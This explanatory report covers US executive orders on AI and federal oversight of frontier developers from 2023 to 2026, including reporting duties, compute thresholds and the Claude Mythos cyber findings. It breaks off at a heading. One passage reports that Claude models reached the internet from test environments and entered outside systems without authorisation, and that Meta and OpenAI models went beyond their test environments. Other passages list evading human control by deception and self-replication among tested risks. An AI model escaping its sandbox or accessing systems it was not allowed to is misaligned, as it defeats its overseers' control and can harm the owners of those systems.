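# US executive orders on AI and federal oversight of frontier developers

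## What is an executive order, and who are the frontier developers?

Since 2023, US federal policy towards the companies that build the most capable AI models has rested mostly on documents signed by presidents, and much less on laws passed by Congress. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required those companies to report to the government. President Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025, and for the next year his own orders aimed mainly to remove burdens on the industry. By contrast, the order he signed in June 2026 invites developers to let the government examine certain models before release. A White House task force and a pledge by six companies followed in the autumn. How much a policy document obliges a company to do depends first on what kind of document it is.

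### What an executive order is

An executive order is a signed, published instruction from the president to federal agencies. This is a working definition. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, explains that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term or gives presidents a general power to issue such orders. Courts and scholars still accept the power as part of the office, and presidents have used it since George Washington asked department heads for "a clear account" of their affairs.

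An executive order has legal effect only if it rests on a power the president already holds, either under Article II of the Constitution or because Congress has delegated it, normally in an earlier statute. As head of the executive branch, the president can tell agencies how to do their work, but generally needs a statute to order a private company to do something. A House committee observed in 1957 that executive orders govern officials and agencies and usually affect private individuals only indirectly. Because Biden's order demanded reports from AI developers, it invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defense.

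An executive order ordinarily directs federal agencies, not private companies. On September 29, 2026, for example, Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" in official communications, as Compton reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The order applies to a press officer at the Commerce Department, but not to anyone at Google. Trump also called on Congress to write the new term into law, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

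Executive orders usually follow a process set out in an order that John F. Kennedy issued in 1962. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, circulates a draft among the agencies concerned, often through three drafts and three rounds of comments. The Justice Department then checks form and legality, the Office of the Federal Register looks for clerical errors, and the president signs. A president who skips these steps faces no legal consequence, and Richards notes that some significant orders have skipped them.

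Federal law requires executive orders to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, unless they have no general legal effect or bind only federal agencies and their staff. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, appeared there as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) three days after he signed it and took up three pages. Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), took up 36.

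An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it or a president changes it. A president can do that with another signature, for any reason and without consulting anyone. Biden's AI order, for example, lasted less than fifteen months. Richards traces an older example through four presidencies, a small requirement that federal contractors post notices telling workers they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush imposed it in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001 and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009.

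Revoking an order does not by itself undo what agencies did under it. When Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on how agencies make rules, he also had to tell agencies to rescind the rules and guidelines that implemented them. Congress can also nullify an order that rests on delegated power, refuse to fund it, or write its terms into a statute so that no later president can undo them alone, as it did with a set of sanctions on Russia. But a president can veto a bill that would end an order, and one study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of executive orders.

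### How an order differs from other instruments

A statute can bind anyone it covers and can carry penalties. An agency rule, or regulation, gets its force from a statute that authorizes the agency to make it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and respond to the significant ones when it issues the final rule. This can take years, and an agency that wants to withdraw the rule usually has to repeat the process. Presidents are exempt from these requirements because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that courts cannot review a president's own actions under the act. Agencies that carry out an executive order are not exempt, so opponents often sue them instead of the president.

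Agency guidance is a statement of how an agency interprets the law or what it recommends. It does not bind the public, although a company that depends on the agency's goodwill may treat it as binding.

A presidential memorandum differs from an executive order mostly in its title. The Justice Department's lawyers concluded in 2000 that the two have the same legal effect when their substance is the same. The other difference is that a memorandum has to appear in the Federal Register only if the president determines that it has general legal effect.

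A voluntary pledge has no legal mechanism to enforce it. Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it to reporters as morally binding (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | How it ends |
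|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Anyone it covers, companies included | Agencies, prosecutors and courts; sometimes private parties | Congress repeals it, or a court strikes it down |
| Agency rule (notice and comment) | Those whom a statute lets the agency regulate | The agency and the courts | A new rulemaking, an act of Congress or a court ruling |
| Executive order | Federal agencies; companies only where a statute gives the president that power | The president, over officials; agencies and courts where a statute backs it | A later order, an act of Congress (within limits) or a court ruling |
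| Presidential memorandum | As for an executive order | As for an executive order | A later presidential directive, an act of Congress (within limits) or a court ruling |
| Agency guidance | Nobody outside government, as a rule | Nobody directly; the agency can still enforce the underlying law | The agency withdraws it |
| Voluntary pledge | The signatories, in honour only | Nobody, unless breaking the promise violates some other law | A signatory stops keeping it |

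An executive order can tell an agency to begin a rulemaking, and the same order can also contain a voluntary scheme. Executive Order 14409 has a voluntary scheme, in which deadlines bind the National Security Agency and several departments, but the companies whose models it concerns can choose not to take part.

### The closing clauses

The last section of an order is typically administrative, as the American Bar Association notes in *What Is an Executive Order*, and its wording hardly varies between orders. Section 5 of Executive Order 14409 is a standard example. It requires agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations", preserves the authority they already have by law, and specifies that the order creates no enforceable rights. It also assigns the cost of printing the order to the Department of War, the administration's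 current name for the Department of Defense.

The words about applicable law mean that the order gives officials no new power. If an instruction in the order conflicts with a statute, the statute prevails. The phrase also helps the government in court, since its lawyers can argue that an order confined to lawful acts cannot itself be unlawful. Judges do not always accept this argument. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that similar wording did not save Trump's order withholding grants from "sanctuary" cities, because the order's plain text commanded something that only Congress could authorise.

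The words about appropriations mean that an order provides no money. Agencies must pay for new duties out of funds that Congress has already granted, or wait for more. Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days. A month after the signing, the Congressional Research Service wrote in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it was unclear how the government would fund the work, because the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its 2027 budget.

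The disclaimer of rights prevents anyone from suing to enforce the order. A developer can't sue under it if an agency misses a deadline, and neither can a rural hospital that never receives the security tools the order mentions, though either may have a claim under another law. Enforcing the order is up to the president, who can press officials to comply or choose not to.

### Frontier models and the companies that build them

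A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Frontier models are hard to define in law because the technology keeps changing. Biden's order defined them mainly by the amount of computation used in training. Executive Order 14409 instead uses the model's ability to carry out cyber operations. It defines a "covered frontier model" as one that passes a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency through a classified benchmarking process. A model can therefore be among the most capable of its time without being covered by the order.

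As of December 2026, the leading American frontier developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta, and xAI (Grok), which has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. All five signed the Accord. The sixth signatory, Nvidia, is relevant here mainly because it makes chips that AI companies use to train and run their models. Microsoft did not sign, but in May 2026 it agreed, along with Google and xAI, to give the government early versions of its models for evaluation, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

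Governments single these companies out partly because their models can be misused. A model that can find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. The Congressional Research Service likens the treatment of advanced AI under Executive Order 14409 to that of sensors, lasers and avionics. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, covers those technologies because they have both civilian and military uses. New abilities also tend to appear first in the newest models, so early access can give defenders time to fix their systems before everyone else can use the models. Because few companies work at the frontier, the government can cover most frontier development with a handful of agreements.

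The developers themselves have given reasons for concern. In a leaked prospectus that Basu describes, Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". By the end of September 2026, the company had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into outside systems without authorisation. Mascellino adds that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents in which models went beyond their test environments.

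The government also has a less cautious motive, because it wants to use these models itself. It is a customer of the same companies whose products it proposes to examine, and a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

### The agencies involved

- NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards; it has no general power to enforce them.
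- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the NIST unit that tests frontier models, and went by the name AI Safety Institute until 2025.
- NSA, the National Security Agency, is the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency and decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers.
- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, belongs to the Department of Homeland Security; it can issue binding security directives to civilian agencies and advises operators of critical infrastructure.
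- BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security, runs the Commerce Department's export controls, including those on advanced chips.
- OMB, besides reviewing draft orders, oversees agency budgets and tells agencies how to buy and use AI.
- The White House science office, formally the Office of Science and Technology Policy, advises the president on technology; its director has usually also been the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, the title that appears in Executive Order 14409.

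### Main instruments, 2023 to December 2026

- July 21, 2023: Seven AI companies give the Biden White House voluntary safety commitments.
- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- August 29, 2024: The AI Safety Institute announces agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on access to new models for testing.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148.
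- January 23, 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which the Federal Register (2025) carries on January 31.
- July 2025: Trump releases an AI Action Plan and signs an order against ideological bias in the models that agencies use, both of which appear in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
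- November 24, 2025: Trump signs the order that Ballotpedia reproduces in *Executive Order*, launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI.
- December 2025: Trump signs an order aimed at state AI laws, which the Federal Register publishes as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- March 2026: The administration issues a National Policy Framework for AI, with recommendations to Congress.
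- May 2026: Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let CAISI evaluate early versions of their models.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on frontier models and cybersecurity.
- June 5, 2026: Trump issues National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI for national security.
- August 4, 2026: The White House goes over the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 with developers and has no plans to publish it, as Forlini reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).
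- September 29, 2026: Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
- September 29, 2026: Trump signs the order that renames AI in federal usage.
- October 4, 2026: Trump announces the "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, ABC News reports in *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026); it has four members, with Jay Clayton at their head, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026).

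## What did federal policy ask of frontier developers from 2023 to 2025?

Until 2023, presidential orders on AI placed no requirements on the companies that developed it. Trump signed two such orders in his first term. One of them, Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), directed agencies to make AI research a budget priority, open more federal data to researchers and plan the government's role in writing technical standards. It also directed OMB to write a memorandum for agencies that regulate uses of AI, and to consider in it ways to reduce barriers to the technology. The order defined AI as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which, read literally, excludes any model that a company paid for itself.

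Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (December 2020), covered only the government's own use of AI. It set nine principles for civilian agencies, which had to list their uses of AI and fix or retire any that broke the principles. It did not apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, or any research and development.

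The Biden White House first asked something of frontier developers in July 2023, when it sought promises that no law required. Biden met AI executives at the White House on July 21 (Groll and Vasquez, 2023, *White House executive order on AI seeks to address security risks*). Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, to report publicly on what their models could do, and to work on ways of marking AI-generated content. Three months later, Biden turned part of the list into a legal duty to report.

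### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

Most of Executive Order 14110 instructs agencies, but section 4.2 concerns reporting by companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". A foundation model is trained on broad data and can serve many purposes. Under the definition in the Federal Register, a dual-use foundation model also has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

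The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping people without expertise to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop customers from using them.

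The duty was continuous. A company under it had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning and how it protected the process against sophisticated attackers. It had to report who owned and held the model weights and what physical and digital security protected them. Anyone who steals the weights has the model without having paid to train it. The company also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model or try to provoke harmful behaviour from it, and describe what it had done about the problems they found. A separate provision required anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and computing power.

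NIST was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run in certain areas:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and write the code to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or spread itself

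The interim wording covered only testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had never tested its model for self-replication, for example, had no results to report. Section 4.2 also didn't set a standard that models had to meet or let the government delay a release, so a developer could report alarming results in full and still release the model without breaching that section.

The duty rested on the Defense Production Act, as BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, explained in the Federal Register (2024). The act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. A 2012 executive order delegated that power to the Commerce Department, which delegated it to BIS.

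BIS then had to explain how chatbots related to defense supply. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would build foundation models into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing such models and whether they were reliable and secure. This is close to what an industrial survey normally covers. BIS also wanted to know what an adversary or a terrorist could do with a similar model, which is closer to the safety concerns in Biden's order. It tied this to the act by arguing that the government might have to invest in countermeasures. Whether the act covers this second purpose is a separate legal question.

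The order told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that rented their computing power to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The companies would also have to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. This part of the order relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

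### What the compute thresholds caught and missed

Nobody knows for certain what a model can do before it is trained, so the order based its reporting duty, which began before training, on the amount of computation. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

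These numbers are easier to grasp as machine time. If one AI chip performs 4 x 10^14 useful operations per second, 10^26 operations take 2.5 x 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. With 25,000 chips running continuously, the work takes about 2,800 hours, or 116 days. No company does this much computing by accident, since it has to plan the purchase or rental of the chips long beforehand.

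A start-up or a well-funded university laboratory could, however, reach the biological threshold of 10^23 operations. At the same speed, this would take about 69,000 chip-hours, or 29 days on 100 chips.

The cluster threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. The 25,000 chips in the example deliver 10^19 useful operations per second, but chips run below their theoretical maximum during training. If the useful rate is 40% of the maximum, the 25,000 chips count as 2.5 x 10^19, and a cluster would need 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. A company could therefore have had to report its model to the government but not the cluster that trained it.

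A compute threshold is useful to a regulator because a company can calculate the figure from its own plans before the model exists, and nobody has to agree first on a test of dangerousness. It also exempts nearly all companies. In September 2024, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It added that the lowest threshold in the order "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". That almost certainly wasn't true of the biological threshold, but for general models it means that the order was aimed at the next generation rather than products already in use.

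The disadvantage of a computation threshold is that the computation used to train a model is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. Better training methods let a later model match an earlier one with less computation. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model's total will not include the computation used to train the large one. Developers can improve some models after training by giving them better tools or more time to work on each answer. Conversely, a developer would have had to report an enormous model with no particular ability in weapons or hacking, because under the interim rule the amount of computation alone was enough to require a report.

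*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the reliance on computing thresholds. Biden's order required the Commerce Department to revise the technical conditions, including the threshold, regularly after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. BIS expected more companies to exceed the threshold as the technology spread, and thought that revisions might limit the increase. But raising the threshold would only have reduced over-reporting. To cover small, capable models, the government would have needed a measure of capability, and there was no agreed measure in 2023.

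### One survey and a rule that never took effect

BIS met its first deadline. On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90 days ran out, it issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. BIS later referred to companies that had completed the survey but did not name them. Their answers are not public, because the Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish them unless the president finds that withholding them would be contrary to national defense.

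The order called for information on an ongoing basis, so a single survey did not satisfy it. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required companies to notify it by email every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds that was under way or planned for the next six months. For example, a developer planning to start the 116-day run described above on September 1 would have had to include it in its April 15 notice, which covered plans up to October 15. BIS would then have sent questions, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one. After its last reportable activity, the developer would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

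The questions had to cover the subjects in Biden's order, but BIS could also ask for "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, or about risks to national security. This open-ended item probably concerned companies worried about regulation more than the paperwork did. BIS estimated that the paperwork would take all the new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15 of them, each would spend about 333 hours, roughly two months of one employee's time, at a company that was spending heavily on a single training run.

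The proposal did not copy the order's thresholds exactly.

| What triggers a report | Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | BIS proposal (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations to train the model | A training run of more than 10^26 operations |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | Machines in one data centre, with links above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second | Links above 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second; no requirement that the machines share a data centre |

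Some of these changes could have affected which companies had to report. BIS dropped the requirement that machines be in a single data centre, so its rule would have covered a company that linked machines across several sites. It also applied the threshold to each training run instead of each model. A developer that trained one model in several runs, each below 10^26 operations, might therefore have owed a report under the order's wording but not under the rule's. BIS also specified how to count operations, treating a multiplication followed by an addition as two, as the industry does. Without such a convention, two companies doing identical work could have arrived at totals that differed by a factor of two.

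Comments on the proposed rule closed on October 11, 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises a mid-November copy in which the rule was still a proposal. Two months later, Trump revoked the order that the rule was meant to carry out, and quarterly reporting never began. In practice, the compulsory part of Biden's policy towards frontier developers amounted to one survey.

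### The revocation and Executive Order 14179

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Executive Order 14148, cancels 78 orders and memoranda. Biden's AI order is the 59th, between an order ending Covid vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump condemned the "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" of the previous administration and discussed diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but did not mention AI.

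Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179. He wrote that certain existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that the country had to develop systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order made it US policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It placed no duty on developers.

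The new order required the president's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that obstructed the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed, and grant any available exemptions in the meantime. OMB had 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Work done under Biden's order stayed in place until officials changed it.

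The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan. They published it on July 23, 2025, signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio. Rubio, the Secretary of State, signed as acting national security adviser (*Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). The plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies on subjects ranging from power lines to export deals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out the same day that its value would depend on later orders and agency action (*Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, 2025).

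### The administration's case and the replies to it

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) starts from the premise that the United States is in a race. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. It concludes that private companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" and that AI is too important "to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It describes Biden's actions on AI as dangerous and says his order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

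By saying "foreshadowed", the administration more or less conceded that the order was not itself such a regime, and the BIS estimates support this, at least for section 4.2. Its complaint was therefore about what would have come next, and that complaint had some basis. Section 4.3 of Biden's order told officials to prepare steps for making AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Biden also promised "rigorous regulation" in a passage on civil rights. But the mandate in section 4.3 concerned the owners and operators of infrastructure, and neither passage gave the government power to approve or refuse a frontier model, so the idea that reporting would lead to licensing was an inference.

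The administration also argued that regulation protects big companies from small ones. The plan quotes Vice President JD Vance, who said at a Paris summit in February 2025 that onerous rules on AI development would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology. This is a serious argument against rules with high fixed costs, which a large company can absorb but a start-up can't. It is weak against a duty that began at 10^26 operations and applied to at most 15 companies, all of them rich, but would be stronger against the biological threshold, which a small company could reach.

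Critics made the opposite complaint, that the new policy favoured incumbents. Edwards (2025), in *White House unveils sweeping plan to “win” global AI race through deregulation*, reported that they saw the Action Plan as a big favour to Big Tech. Industry leaders welcomed it. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, called it "quite strong" in a collection of reactions at the American Presidency Project, and praised its emphasis on removing roadblocks. Approval from companies doesn't show that a policy is bad, and Box is not a frontier developer. The critics' case is stronger on the repeal of section 4.2, because the companies it relieved were, by BIS's own description, those with vast computing power.

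The remaining charge, ideological bias, had nothing to do with the reporting duty and does not explain why the government should stop asking companies how well they guard their model weights. It makes more sense as an objection to other parts of Biden's order, whose guiding principles included "advancing equity and civil rights". The Action Plan accordingly told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. It also recommended that the government buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias", and an order on government purchases followed the same month.

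The AI Action Plan contains a better argument for mandatory reporting than its critics seem to have offered. It says that the dangers in American frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon possess, and that understanding them as they emerge is vital for national defense. BIS had justified the survey and the proposed rule in much the same terms. If the information is vital, there is at least a case for giving the government the power to demand it. As far as the plan gives an answer, it is that the administration could get what it needed by working with the companies.

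### What survived

Some of the legal authority behind Biden's policy outlasted the order because it came from earlier presidential actions. In a March 2025 letter formally notifying the Speaker of the House of the revocation, Trump confirmed that the 2015 emergency over cyberattacks remained in effect. This preserved the legal basis for rules on cloud companies, although the instruction to write them was gone. Trump also left in place the 2012 order that gave the Commerce Department its information-gathering power under the Defense Production Act, so BIS kept the general authority it had cited for surveying AI developers even after it lost its mandate to do so.

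A 2024 framework that also stayed in effect requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that attest to screening their orders, so that no one can easily order the parts of a dangerous pathogen. The Action Plan called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), no government-wide replacement had appeared as of August 2026, and the 2024 framework still applied. Although the administration generally opposed regulation, it wanted firmer rules for laboratories that buy DNA than for companies whose models might help design it. One explanation is that the laboratories take federal money, so the government can attach conditions without a new law.

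Of the Biden-era policies that continued under Trump, government testing mattered most to frontier developers. The Action Plan recommended that CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", and that agencies recruit leading AI researchers to keep the evaluations up to date. Among these risks, the plan named cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Biden's definition of a dual-use model had covered all of these except explosives.

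The plan's list of risks to test for omits Biden's remaining example, a model that escapes human control by deception. Elsewhere, the plan says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposes a research programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces what it does) and on methods of control. It presents this research mainly as a way to make AI dependable enough for defense and other work where lives are at stake. The Congressional Research Service describes the wider change as an apparent shift from AI safety, such as giving systems human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattack. That is a fair description of the change in emphasis, but it overstates the break, because much of Biden's reporting duty already concerned weapons, hacking and theft.

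People who agreed on little else about regulation supported this part of the plan. Bullock put it first among his ten highlights. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also approved of the government staying at the forefront of such evaluations in its *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*. The Wilson Center counted seven of the plan's 103 recommendations as complete by late August 2026, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress. It could not verify the other 33 from public sources. Model evaluation was among the areas with more progress, but the results the center cites concern Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3), and it found no public record of how agencies used those results.

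Federal access to American models depended on the agreements that the AI Safety Institute had made with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which let NIST test each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements were based on the companies' consent rather than on section 4.2, so its repeal did not cancel them. They had limits that a reporting rule would not have had. The Congressional Research Service notes that they left out other frontier companies and did not provide for publishing anything about the tests. After the repeal, no executive order required a developer that chose not to sign such an agreement to tell the government that it was training a frontier model.

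## Why did the administration turn to frontier models in spring 2026?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company had already been discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials. Within a month, the administration, which had spent a year removing burdens on AI developers, was considering whether to require them to get clearance before releasing a model. The order Trump signed on June 2 instead sets up only a voluntary process, and its wording is almost identical to that of a draft he had declined to sign twelve days earlier.

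### What Mythos could do

Mythos is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos found nearly all of them without human steering and wrote many of the programs needed to exploit them.

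The company described three examples that developers had since fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

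Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. By June 2 these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

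All of this comes from the company that made the model. The best outside check is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute first gave Mythos "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute then tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

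The simulated network was an easy target because it had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say how it would perform against strong defences. Mythos failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. In May, a newer version passed the industrial simulation in three of ten attempts and the first simulation in six of ten, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

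These tests support Anthropic's central claim of a large jump in ability and suggest that the jump was not limited to Anthropic. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the cyber capabilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, or growing roughly threefold a year. In February it shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, or roughly sixfold growth a year. Both Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

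### Why it moved officials who opposed AI rules

Officials could act on Mythos without giving up their objections to Biden's policy, because the 2025 Action Plan had already listed cyberattacks among the risks that the government should test for. The risk became specific in April because Mythos had found flaws in software in use at banks and government offices, and anyone with a comparable model might find the same ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with Wall Street chief executives to warn them (Newsday, 2026).

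The government also depended on Anthropic's decisions about who could use the model. Federal agencies scrambled to get access, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank. This was awkward because earlier in the year the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. By early May the White House was preparing guidance to let agencies get around the designation, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

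Anthropic had chosen to hold Mythos back, but the next developer to build such a model might release it. In an interview that Fortune (2026) covered, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, which coordinates White House economic policy, called Mythos "the first" of its kind and argued that the government had to build a system for the models that would follow.

### The "FDA for AI"

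At the end of April, the office of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, began working with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies on an executive order. The office's lawyers asked industry representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. Officials from several departments also negotiated over the wording, but a source told Politico that the draft never went through the formal inter-agency process.

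In the first week of May, the administration had not settled on an approach. The New York Times reported that the White House might create a working group of executives and officials to design a review process. Some officials wanted the government to see new models before their release but have no power to block them. On May 6 Hassett went further, telling Fox Business that future models should reach the public only "after they’ve been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (quoted in Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so the comparison implied that developers would need a licence to release a model.

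White House chief of staff Susie Wiles wrote on X the same day that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race*, 2026). Two weeks later, the administration had dropped the licence. Mitchell's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (2026) reported on May 20 that vetting would be voluntary and that the order would postpone deciding what to do about a model the government considered unsafe.

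### The cancelled signing

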